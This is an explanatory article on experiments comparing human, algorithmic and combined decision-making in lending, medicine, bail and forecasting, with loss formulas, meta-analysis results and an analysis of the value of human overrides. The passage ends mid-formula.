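# Algorithmic decisions and human control: performance and welfare in experiments

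## Who decides and how the outcome is scored

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a computed prediction or recommendation to decide something a person would otherwise decide by judgment, such as whether to grant a loan, whether a scan shows disease or whether an arrestee should have to post bail. The algorithm can be a table of points, a statistical model, a neural network that reads images or a large language model. In many of these tasks it predicts better than most of the people who do the job, which is a reason to let it decide alone, but the person it replaces may have known something that was not in the data. Economists, computer scientists and statisticians run experiments to measure what is gained and lost when the algorithm takes over. Their results depend heavily on the roles they gave the person and the algorithm, and on what they counted as a good outcome.

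### The decision regimes

Suppose a bank receives an application for a car loan. Its loan officer can read the file and talk to the applicant, while its algorithm estimates the probability of default from the file alone.

If the officer decides without seeing the score, the regime is *human alone*. If she sees the score before deciding, she is an *assisted human*. Under *full automation*, the bank refuses if the score is above a cut-off and pays out if it is below, and no employee can change the result. The bank can also let the algorithm decide but give the officer a right to *override* it. An override is a human decision that replaces the one the algorithm recommended or made.

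Assistance and a right to override differ in what happens when the officer does nothing. An assisted officer has to decide every file, whereas with a right to override, the algorithm's decision stands unless she steps in. If she is too busy or bored to do so, the bank has something close to full automation. The value of her interventions depends on how many errors they correct, how many correct decisions they reverse, and what her time costs.

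A further option is *selective delegation*, a rule that sends each case to the algorithm, to a human or to an assisted human, depending on the case. The bank might automate the files with very high or very low scores and leave the middle to the officer. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, write such a rule down for an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays, some of them with predictions from a neural network published in 2019. For a case with algorithmic prediction *s*, the rule picks the option τ (algorithm, human, or assisted human) that minimises

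$$m \cdot V_\tau(s) + C_\tau$$

where *V* is the expected loss from wrong decisions, measured in missed diagnoses, *m* is the money value of one missed diagnosis, and *C* is the cost of human time, which is zero if the algorithm decides. One might expect the unassisted human never to win this comparison, since extra information cannot hurt a person who uses it correctly. For an ideal reasoner that is right: the rule automates the cases where the algorithm is confident and shows a human the prediction in the rest. Someone who weighs the prediction badly can do worse with it than without it, though, and then it makes sense to withhold it in some cases.

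In most of the experimental evidence, a person makes the final decision after receiving an algorithm's input. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, and more than 95% of the human-AI systems it covered worked this way. Only three experiments fixed in advance which parts of the task went to the person and which to the machine.

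### Expected loss

To compare regimes one needs a score. Call a case positive if the decision-maker flags it as bad, which for the bank means predicting default and refusing the loan. A false positive is then a refusal of someone who would have repaid, and a false negative is a loan to someone who defaults. The expected loss of a decision rule, per case, is

$$L = P(\mathrm{FP}) \cdot c_{FP} + P(\mathrm{FN}) \cdot c_{FN} + c_T$$

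that is, the probability of each kind of error times its cost, plus the cost of human time. Versions of this formula run through the literature. Agarwal and colleagues give their radiologists a payoff of zero for a correct decision and a separate loss for each kind of error. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, set the cost of a false negative to one and express the cost of a false positive as a multiple of it, so that a single number carries the whole judgment about which error is worse.

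Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, of whom 100 would default and 900 would repay. Each bad loan costs the bank €5,000, each good customer turned away costs it €500 in lost interest, and the officer's time costs €20 per file. The algorithm costs nothing to run. These numbers are invented.

| | Officer alone | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters who get a loan (of 100) | 30 | 40 |
| Good borrowers refused (of 900) | 90 | 40 |
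| Correct decisions | 88% | 92% |
| Bank's loss from bad loans | €150,000 | €200,000 |
| Bank's lost interest | €45,000 | €20,000 |
| Officer's time | €20,000 | €0 |
| **Bank's loss per application** | **€215** | **€220** |
| Good applicants' loss from refusals | €90,000 | €40,000 |
| **Loss per application, bank and applicants** | **€305** | **€260** |

The formula gives 0.09 × 500 + 0.03 × 5,000 + 20 = 215 for the officer and 0.04 × 500 + 0.04 × 5,000 = 220 for the algorithm.

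### Accuracy, payoff and welfare

*Accuracy* is the share of correct decisions, so every error counts as equally bad. The algorithm is more accurate, with 80 errors against 120.

The *decision-maker's payoff* counts the gains and losses that fall on whoever makes the decision, here the bank. By that score the officer is ahead by €5 a file despite her 40 extra mistakes, because one bad loan costs as much as ten lost customers and she lets ten fewer bad loans through. (The officer's private payoff may be different again. If her manager blames her for defaults and never hears about the customers she turned away, she will refuse more people than the bank would like.)

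*Welfare* counts the effects on everyone the decision touches, including the human time it takes and any value that control has in itself. Suppose a good applicant who is refused loses €1,000, by taking a more expensive loan elsewhere or going without the car, and a defaulter gains nothing on balance. The algorithm is then ahead by €45 a file, as the bottom row of the table shows. But people sometimes give up expected payoff to make a decision themselves, which is called a control premium. If deciding were worth more than €45 a file to the officer, she would be ahead again, even though the error rates are the same throughout.

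Economists have long distinguished payoff from welfare, and machine learning research has adopted the distinction. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) models a policymaker who pursues both a private return, such as revenue, and a public objective, defined as the sum of individual welfare, and traces the trade-off between them. *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning* (2024) considers people who adapt to the rule that judges them. It constructs a case where the rule that is best for both the decision-maker and the people judged can still lower social welfare, defined in that model as how much people genuinely improve. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) argues that when a commercial platform runs the system, a third party has to align the platform's incentives with what society wants, because the platform will pursue profit.

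Vaccaro and colleagues note that many of the studies they pooled score performance by overall accuracy alone. They ask researchers to also report completion time, financial cost and the practical consequences of different errors.

### Three comparisons

Even under the same scoring method, an assisted human's result can look good or bad depending on what it is compared with. Studies compare it with the result of the human alone, the algorithm alone, or the better of the two.

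In one task in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people had to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. According to figures from Vaccaro and colleagues, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI system alone 73%, and people with the system 69%. The combination was 14 percentage points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone, which is the strictest comparison because the AI was the better of the two. A paper that reports only the gain leaves out that human involvement reduced accuracy. In another task in the same study, people identified birds in photographs with an AI system that was also 73% accurate. People alone reached 81% and the combination reached 90%, which was better than either alone.

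*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) states the conditions formally. Let *X* be the correct answer, *H* the human's answer, *A* the algorithm's and *F* the final one. Human augmentation means Pr(*F* = *X*) > Pr(*H* = *X*). Synergy also requires Pr(*F* = *X*) > Pr(*A* = *X*). The bird task meets both conditions, but the review task meets only the condition for augmentation.

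Averages over many experiments are closer to the hotel-review result. They are usually reported as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. In the 2024 meta-analysis, combinations beat humans alone by 0.64 and fell short of the better of human or AI alone by 0.23. The newer meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and relies on AI agents to find and code the studies. Its estimates are a gain of 0.53 over humans alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better of the two. The shortfall rests on less evidence than the gain, because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a test of the AI alone, and without that test nobody can tell whether the person added anything in the other 91%.

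In some settings, the human alone is still the right baseline. If the law requires a judge to decide, it matters little that an algorithm would do better unsupervised, and the useful comparison is between the judge with and without help. Comparing the combination with the better of human and algorithm is also slightly biased against the combination, because in a small experiment the better of two averages is partly the result of chance. I don't expect this bias to explain a shortfall of this size, and it doesn't justify leaving out the result for the algorithm alone.

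### What random assignment identifies

All three comparisons require an estimate of how the same cases would have turned out under a different regime. If a coin toss determines which files reach the officer with a score attached, the two groups of files differ only by chance, and any difference in results beyond chance is the effect of showing the score. With hotel reviews, the researcher knows the right answer to every item, so it is also easy to measure the algorithm's performance on its own.

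Outside the laboratory, a decision often prevents researchers from observing the outcome they need to evaluate it. If a bank refuses an applicant, for example, no one can observe whether that person would have defaulted. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and Ben-Michael and colleagues address it using a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The algorithm used a fixed formula to compute a risk score from age and criminal history, and the score led to a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature. The judge received the algorithm's output in a random half of cases. The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests.

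A false positive in this setting is cash bail for someone who would have behaved if released without it. Nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved without it. But because cases are randomly assigned to be decided with or without the recommendation, the share of arrestees who would have behaved must be the same in both groups, apart from chance. So if the judge correctly releases two fewer people per hundred when shown the recommendation, the judge must be wrongly demanding bail from two more. This gives the difference in false positives between the groups, though not the level in either. The difference in expected loss between the human alone and the assisted human is therefore also known.

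The trial gives only a range for how well the algorithm would have performed alone. Cases where the judge and the algorithm agree do not affect the comparison between them. When the algorithm called for bail but the judge released the person, the outcome is known. The outcome is unknown for people whom the algorithm would have released but the judge did not, about 9% of cases when the judge did not see the recommendation and 7% when the judge did. The researchers therefore compute the best and worst results the algorithm could have had in those cases. Even so, they could conclude that the algorithm alone would have produced more false positives than the judge. Showing the judge the recommendation did not significantly change the rate of wrong decisions.

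Agarwal and colleagues avoid the problem by having five specialist radiologists assess all 324 patients, regardless of earlier decisions about them. The drawback is that "accuracy" in their study means agreement with this panel.

### Repeated exposure

Randomising case by case assumes that the handling of one case does not depend on whether earlier cases came with a score. Raji and Liu (2025) doubt this assumption in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. They model judges who follow a recommendation more readily the more often they see one, judges who respond less as they see more high-risk warnings, and judges who lose trust as they see the algorithm make mistakes. In the simplest version of the model, a judge ignores the score until it has appeared in more than a fixed share of past cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that shows the score in half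 of all cases will find almost no effect, but a court that then adopts it for every case will see a large one.

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) split the effect of algorithmic assistance into parts. The immediate effect is the effect of receiving assistance for the first time. The habituation effect is the difference between a person who has had assistance all along and one who has only just received it. These add up to the global effect, which compares always having assistance with never having it and is usually what a hospital or a court wants to know. A separate skilling effect compares people who have lost the tool after using it with people who never had it. A negative value means that the former users' own judgment has decayed.

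A case-by-case trial mixes these up. In one of their models, people agree with the algorithm more often the more they have used it. If the algorithm is right 80% of the time, long use raises agreement by 20 percentage points, and half the cases carry a recommendation, their formula implies that a long trial understates the gain in accuracy from full adoption by 6 percentage points. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed dealt with changes in behaviour under repeated exposure. In an earlier analysis of the Dane County trial, Imai and colleagues tested for carry-over between cases and found none, but acknowledged that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

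To remove this bias, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising decision-makers instead of cases. Some always get assistance, some never do, and others start or stop at staggered dates. This design needs more participants than most studies of doctors or judges can recruit. In their simulations of growing agreement, it had a smaller total error than case-by-case assignment only with at least about 175 decision-makers when carry-over was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak.

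Agarwal and colleagues had to pay most of their radiologists by the case, so they compared each participant with himself or herself, which was cheaper. In one of their designs, radiologists read the same 60 patients under four conditions, with and without the algorithm and with and without the clinical history, leaving at least two weeks between encounters with the same patient. Their readings moved toward the algorithm's prediction when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it in an earlier session, so the gap seems to have prevented carryover. The order of conditions did not affect diagnostic quality, although the radiologists got faster with practice. The gap addresses memory of a particular patient, but a design with four sessions does not test for reliance that builds up over months of daily use.

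## How much performance improves when the algorithm decides

The broadest evidence on full automation comes from experiments that tested people, an AI system and the two together on the same task. For their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases in July 2023 and kept 74 of 5,126 papers. These papers supplied 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Each had to report all three results, which excluded studies that never tested the AI alone and tasks that either people or the AI cannot do alone. Most of the systems predate generative AI, so the results are best read as evidence about earlier systems.

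The average shortfall of 0.23 against the better of human and AI covers very different situations:

| Experiments | Combination against the better of human and AI (Hedges' *g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Human stronger alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

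The last row is the most relevant to full automation, because there the better of the two is the AI working alone. In those experiments, the combination still beat unaided people by 0.74. The overall shortfall therefore depends on which tasks researchers studied. It would have been smaller, or absent, if they had included more tasks that people do well.

In a decision task, participants chose from a fixed set of options, and in a creation task they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, and their average gain could be zero, although the difference from decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that a person who writes with an AI system can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the system. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the system each produced a complete answer,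 and the person had to discard one. Three experiments split the work in advance, but their average effect (+0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to +0.87) is too imprecise to show whether doing so helps.

The shortfall is fairly robust, staying between −0.28 and −0.19 when any single effect size, experiment or paper is left out. The gain over people alone may be overestimated, because smaller studies reported larger gains, a common sign that journals publish favourable results more readily.

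### Why assistance can beat people and lose to automation

Suppose a person is right in a share *h* of cases and the algorithm in a share *a*. Both give an answer to a yes-or-no question, and the person then picks one. When they agree there is nothing to pick, so only the disagreements matter. Suppose also that the person cannot tell who is right, and adopts the algorithm's answer in a share *f* of disagreements. Each adoption gains a correct answer if only the algorithm was right and loses one if only the person was. The net effect is

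$$F = h + f\,(a - h)$$

where *F* is the accuracy of the final decision. For any *f* between 0 and 1, the result lies between *h* and *a*. If the algorithm is the stronger side, assistance beats the human alone and loses to full automation, and it does both at once. An average over many experiments of this kind will show the same two gaps.

The hotel-review experiment fits this pattern. With people at 55% accuracy and the AI system at 73%, the formula gives the observed 69% when *f* is 0.78. Participants who couldn't spot any of the system's errors could have produced this result by accepting its answer in 78% of disagreements.

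To beat the algorithm, a person must correct more errors than they add, so more than half of their overrides must be right. That is hard against a strong algorithm. Assuming that people's errors and the AI's were independent, the AI was right in 69% of the hotel reviews that only one of them judged correctly, so a random override would succeed only 31% of the time. On the same assumption, participants picked the correct answer in about 60% of these cases and would have done better by always deferring to the AI. In the bird task, where people alone outperformed the AI, the same calculation shows that participants picked the correct answer in 86% of such cases.

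The formula implies that if people could not tell good advice from bad, combinations would do worse than the better side alone, even when that side was the human. In the table above, combinations outperformed the human by 0.46 in such cases, so people who are good at a task seem to be good at judging when to take advice on it. Vaccaro and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, since few of the experiments tested it directly.

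### What later reviews found

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the shortfall disappears when the 2024 meta-analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023. One possible explanation is that newer systems or better interfaces closed the gap.

The 2026 update on generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues is evidence against that reading. Almost none of its 420 papers were in the earlier collection, and its shortfall of 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52) is larger than the earlier one. Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall is 0.20, still clearly different from zero. In 2024 the researchers had recommended generative AI for creation tasks as a promising way for humans and AI together to outperform either alone, but on average this has not happened.

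The two reviews disagree on some details. In the first, explanations from the AI made no detectable difference, but in the second they were associated with larger gains over people alone. Dividing the work between person and machine was also associated with better results on both comparisons in the second review. The researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and treat the associations as leads for new experiments. The update's reliance on AI agents is another weakness. A second agent, from a different developer, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, but people checked only 30 papers per stage.

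Another objection is that participants may have had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers of the first review and finds that most experiments never told participants whether their decisions were right. Explanations given with such feedback were associated with human–AI combinations that outperformed both the human and the AI alone, while explanations without feedback were associated with performance losses. The authors call the evidence for feedback tentative because no experiment in the reanalysis was designed to vary it. The objection is still serious, because a loan officer eventually sees which borrowers default, while a participant who classifies 50 images in one session may never find out which answers were right.

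### Better models, same users

If assisted people perform between their own level and the algorithm's, a better algorithm should still improve their performance. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested this with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them recruited online. About 90% of applicants failed the screening, and 79% of those who took part had at least three years of experience. Merali randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of thirteen language models, which ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-5. The nine tasks included reports, statistical tests and vendor contracts, and took 26 minutes on average. Experienced peers graded the work from 0 to 7. Participants earned $15 for a passable submission and $30 for a grade of 5 or more.

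The effect on time is weaker than it appears from the paper's headline numbers. People without AI needed about 1,600 seconds per task. Access to any model saved 101 seconds, or 143 after adjustment for profession and task, but neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Merali reports an 81% rise in base earnings per minute, calculated by dividing the gain by a regression constant of $0.69, whereas the control group's plain average was $0.98. The unadjusted rise is 50%. Because earnings per minute is a ratio, a few people who finish very fast also count heavily in the average.

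Merali also finds that each year of model progress cut task time by about 8%. This estimate partly compares having AI with not having it, because it includes the control group as if its members had a model from November 2022. Among AI users only, a tenfold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train the model) was associated with about 6% less task time, a difference that chance could easily explain (p ≈ 0.31).

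Merali could compare the quality of work by people, AI and the two together only on the analytical and writing tasks, because the chatbots could not operate the external tools that the other tasks required.

| Who produced the work | Average grade (0–7) |
|---|---|
| Professional alone | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Stronger models alone | 5 to 6, the best above 6 |
| Professional with any model | about 4.3 |

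The grades of the models' own answers rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute, but the grades of professionals who used those models did not rise. Professionals using a weak model scored almost a point higher than the model alone, while those using the strongest models scored at least a point lower than the models alone.

The estimated slope for assisted professionals is −0.03, and its standard error implies a 95% interval from about −0.33 to +0.27. This interval excludes a rise as steep as the one for AI alone, but not a rise of a quarter of a point per tenfold increase. The evidence that people captured less than the full improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that they captured none of it.

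The trial was not designed to explain the pattern. Merali suggests that people aim for a fixed standard and stop there. The payment scheme would encourage that, since a 7 earned no more than a 5. But the average grade was below 5, so many participants missed a bonus they could probably have earned by handing in a strong model's answer unchanged. Editing is also only one possible reason for the lower grades. Participants rated their use of the chatbot at 3.6 out of 5, and some may have written much of the work themselves or never obtained an answer as good as the one Merali graded.

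Quality did improve in an earlier trial with 300 professional translators. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) found that a tenfold increase in compute made the work 12.3% faster and raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators. Quality may have improved for translators but not for consultants because a translator can check a sentence against the original, while a consultant has no such reference for a strategy memo.

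### The scaling paradox

A better model could even make joint performance worse. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, derive this possibility from a theoretical model, without an experiment. A worker has *C* hours and needs *t*₀ hours to set up each project. The AI then attempts it and succeeds with probability $1 - e^{-\alpha s}$, where *s* is the scale of the AI system and α measures how well scale translates into success at this kind of task. Finally, the worker spends *t* hours on checking, which repairs a failed attempt with probability $1 - e^{-t}$. The expected number of successful projects is

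$$R = \frac{C}{t + t_0}\left(1 - e^{-\alpha s - t}\right)$$

More checking makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The best amount of checking, *t*, solves $t + t_0 + 1 = e^{\alpha s + t}$ and falls to zero once $\alpha s$ reaches $\ln(1 + t_0)$. When beliefs are accurate, a larger AI system never lowers output.

Problems arise when the worker misjudges α. She can see which version of the system she is using but has to guess how good it is at her task. In this example, a worker has 100 hours, each project takes one hour to set up, and she believes α is about three times its true value. The inputs are invented, and the outputs are calculated from the formula.

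| AI's success rate alone | What the worker believes | Successful projects, accurate belief | Successful projects, overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 11% | 29% | 33.6 | 32.0 |
| 20% | 50% | 35.6 | 20.0 |
| 36% | 75% | 40.8 | 36.0 |
| 50% | 88% | 50.0 | 50.0 |

When the system's success rate rises from 11% to 20%, the overconfident worker's output falls from 32 to 20, well below what she manages without AI. She now thinks half the attempts succeed, so she stops checking and starts twice as many projects as she should. Her output recovers only when the AI's work no longer needs checking. Qi and Wang prove that such a decline must occur once the overestimate passes a threshold that depends on setup time.

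Underestimating the AI does less damage. The worker checks too much and finishes too few projects, but her output never falls as the system improves. If her employer pays for each AI attempt and she does not, the employer may even prefer a mild underestimate, because it wants more checking per project than she would choose with accurate beliefs.

Qi and Wang cite an example of this misjudgment from a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them over 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with the tools and still believed afterwards that they had saved time. This supports the assumption about beliefs, although these programmers did not rush through their work without checking it.

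The model does not explain the results of Merali's trial with consultants, in which professionals scored below the strongest AI models working alone. In the model's formula, checking can only help, so no project turns out worse than the AI's own attempt. To match Merali's results, the model would have to include workers who sometimes replace good work with worse.

### Recent comparisons with professionals

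Some of the clearest comparisons of people, algorithms and the two together come from medicine. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Physicians with a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources, and the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points above the conventional group, so the physicians with access to it achieved about an eighth of that improvement.

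Other trials found more benefit from combining people and algorithms. McDuff and colleagues found that physicians diagnosed more accurately with a language model than with ordinary searching or without it, according to *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*. The order of work may matter too. In the Fortune article *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?*, Kahn (2025) describes a study in which doctors who gave a second opinion on ChatGPT's diagnosis did better than either doctors or ChatGPT alone. When ChatGPT gave the second opinion instead, the result was worse than when ChatGPT worked alone.

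Kahn also reports two comparisons from outside medicine. The evaluation company Vals AI gave legal research questions to four AI products and to lawyers, who could use digital search tools. The lawyers scored 69% and the products between 74% and 78%. Kahn mentions no group of lawyers who used the products, so the result supports automation over lawyers working without them but doesn't show how well lawyers would do with their help. Professors at New York University and Emory University compared advertisements for beauty products. Ads made entirely by AI raised click-through rates by 19%, while human-made ads edited by AI did worse than human-made ads without AI edits. The professors did not test the more usual practice of having a person edit the AI's draft.

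AI working alone does not always outperform professionals. In *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, Wan, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested how well humans and models choose the right medical calculator for a given situation. Two human annotators averaged 79.5% on 100 questions, and the best of nine models, OpenAI's o1, reached 66%. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which generative models had no overall advantage over physicians, and expert physicians were 15.8% more accurate. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so both results are weak evidence about the systems of 2026. They do show that AI's advantage over professionals was far from universal even in the years the physician trials come from.

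Accuracy alone is still a poor guide to how much human work remains with newer systems. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents audit patient records, for example to establish whether a patient's kidneys failed after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. When a system's stated confidence separates its good answers from its bad ones, people can focus their review on the cases it is more likely to get wrong. The researchers work at Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in such evaluations. Their method can also replay saved runs under an assumed model of the reviewer, which is less informative than watching clinicians review cases.

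### Answer keys and raters

The meaning of "better" in these comparisons depends on who or what assigns the score. The tasks involving hotel reviews, bird photographs and the choice of a medical calculator have fixed correct answers. So do most of the clinical audits, although one permitted verdict is that the case is medically ambiguous. A higher score on these tasks means more correct answers, but it is still uncertain whether the test cases resemble real ones. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* notes that GPT-4 did significantly worse on unpublished cases than on published ones, which may have been in its training data.

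Diagnostic trials fall in between, because each written case has a known diagnosis but graders must judge the physicians' reasoning and proposed next steps, which also earn points. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 physicians, three graders agreed on 82% of 400 scored case responses. Their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.80 overall but only 0.58 for one of the five cases.

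Graders judged all the consulting reports and translations in Merali's trials. Random disagreement between graders mostly adds noise to the comparison, but a shared taste can bias it. If graders like complete and fluent text, they will favour language models whether or not the content is more useful. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of studies up to 2025, found that raters often judged AI replies to patients more empathetic, clearer and more complete than those of physicians. The studies had no data on patients' long-term trust, safety or health. The advertising study measured real clicks, which are closer to what a seller wants than ratings are, but people who learned that AI had made an ad were almost a third less likely to buy.

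Merali's finding that strong models' reports scored lower after professionals edited them than when the AI worked alone may not extend to real consulting work. A grade of 6 means that peers thought highly of a report. This is a reasonable measure of writing and analysis, but it does not establish that a client who followed the advice would have done better. The tasks were also simulations, so participants lacked the knowledge of a client that might have justified their edits. A consultant at work may know, for example, that the client distrusts a supplier or that last year's figures were wrong, and can correct a draft accordingly.

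## Whether human overrides correct errors or add them

A consultant overrides a chatbot by rewriting its draft, and a judge overrides an algorithm by detaining someone it would have released. Finding out whether such overrides help requires counting both the errors they correct and the errors they add.

### The break-even condition

The *override value* is the loss avoided by correcting the algorithm's errors, minus the loss from reversing its correct decisions and the cost of human time. Suppose an algorithm decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer checks every case, corrects 40 of the errors (40%) and reverses 45 of the 900 correct decisions (5%), so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%.

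This reviewer is fairly good at distinguishing wrong decisions from correct ones, since she is eight times as likely to override a wrong one. But correct decisions are nine times as common, so she overrides slightly more correct decisions than wrong ones.

Let *e* be the algorithm's error rate, *r* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and *w* the share of its correct decisions that she reverses. If every error costs ℓ and each review costs *c* in time, the override value per case is

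$$V = \ell\,[\,e\,r - (1-e)\,w\,] - c$$

If her time is free, this is positive only when

$$\frac{r}{w} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

In the example the left side is 8 and the right side is 9. To break even, the reviewer would have to catch 45% of the errors instead of 40%, or reverse 4.4% of the correct decisions instead of 5%. Her time adds to the loss. If an error costs €500 and a review costs €2, the five additional errors cost €2,500 and the reviewing another €2,000. (The formula treats all errors as equally costly, and the break-even point moves if they are not.)

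The better the algorithm, the more selective a reviewer has to be. The next table keeps the same reviewer and changes only the algorithm.

| Algorithm's error rate | Errors fixed per 1,000 cases | Correct decisions spoiled | Net effect | *r*/*w* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 40 | +40 | 4 |
| 10% | 40 | 45 | −5 | 9 |
| 5% | 20 | 47.5 | −27.5 | 19 |
| 2% | 8 | 49 | −41 | 49 |

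A reviewer who was useful with the old system can therefore do harm with its replacement, even if she is just as good at her job. In practice, *r* and *w* will probably change too. The errors that remain in a better system may be harder to spot, and people may check less carefully when they expect few errors.

### Adjusting a forecast

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested overrides in a forecasting task. In autumn 2021, 292 people in Zurich, most of them students, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. They saw nine facts about each high-school student, such as the family's socio-economic status and the student's favourite subject. Participants were paid for one randomly drawn forecast. They earned 15 Swiss francs if it was within 5 percentiles of the truth, less if it was further off, and nothing beyond 25 percentiles.

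Participants made 20 forecasts in blocks of five. Before each block, they chose to receive recommendations from either a statistical model or another person who had done the task earlier. The researchers selected the human forecasts so that the two sources differed by at most two percentiles on any profile, and told participants that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. In the delegation condition (108 people), the recommendation became the forecast, so choosing the model meant full automation. In the adjustable condition (184 people), the recommendation was already in the answer box, and participants could submit it or change it as they liked.

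*Uptake* is the share of people or decisions for which an available algorithm is used. Participants in the delegation condition chose the algorithm over the equally accurate human in 66% of choices. When they could adjust the recommendation, uptake was 7 percentage points higher (p = 0.01). The difference may be less certain than its p-value suggests, because 0.01 is about the value obtained by treating all 1,168 choices as independent, even though each person made four choices and much of the difference comes from people who picked the algorithm every time. Unlike in the delegation condition, the choice of source in the adjustable condition took effect only 60% of the time, so that the researchers could observe people working with advice they had not asked for. Everyone had to take advice from one of the two sources, so the result concerns the choice between two advisers, not between an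 algorithm and one's own judgment.

The paper's full title promises "increasing uptake, but decreasing accuracy", and the second half of that needs some care.

| Comparison | Result | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, delegated against adjustable forecasts | 17.4 against 18.0 percentiles | Yes (p = 0.04) |
| Average error in the adjustable condition, algorithm's against person's recommendation | 18.3 against 17.7 percentiles | No |
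| Share of recommendations adjusted, smaller against larger errors | 64% against 60% | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| Size of adjustment, smaller against larger errors | 11.3 against 9.6 percentiles | Yes (p < 0.001) |

Letting people adjust forecasts reduced accuracy by 0.6 percentiles, or about 3% of the average error, across the algorithm's forecasts and human ones combined. The loss was not significantly larger for the algorithm's forecasts than for another person's. People were equally likely to adjust either kind, but they made slightly smaller changes to the algorithm's.

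Participants adjusted 63% of all recommendations, so rubber-stamping was not the main problem. Their changes averaged about 11 percentiles. An upward change of that size improves the forecast if the recommendation was more than about 5.5 percentiles too low and worsens it otherwise.

In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants changed recommendations with larger errors less often, and by less, than the others (last two rows of the table). This is the most troubling finding for anyone who wants a human to step in when an algorithm is badly wrong. An error counted as larger if the recommendation was at least 26 percentiles off, which was true of the worst quarter. The pattern also holds when error size is treated as a continuous measure.

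The model's large errors in this experiment were probably the hardest to detect, because participants saw the same nine facts as the model. If a student from a poor family who dislikes maths does brilliantly in the test, the model will be far off, but a reviewer could not tell this from the profile. A reviewer with contextual information, meaning relevant facts that the algorithm does not see, might do better. The experiment does show that non-experts add little by reviewing the same facts, and that they don't notice this. Participants who could adjust the forecasts rated their confidence at 48 out of 100, against 41 among those who could not, although their forecasts were slightly worse. They also got no feedback that could have corrected this impression.

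### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

Professionals who decide real cases with additional information provide a harder test of the idea that overrides do harm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city and 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The paper appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, but the figures here come from the 2023 working paper.

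The algorithm was a simple table of points for things like age, prior convictions and pending charges. It recommended detention in the riskiest 16% of cases and release in the rest. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. By law they could consider only the risk of misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime, so the misconduct rate is a reasonable measure of how well they decided.

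The selective labels problem from the Dane County trial also arises here, because the judges detained some people whom the algorithm would have released.

Angelova and colleagues begin by taking leniency out of the comparison. If a judge releases 85% of defendants, they compare her with an algorithm that releases the 85% with the lowest risk scores, so that only the choice of people differs. For judge *j*, the effect of overriding is

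$$\Delta_j = M_j - A_j$$

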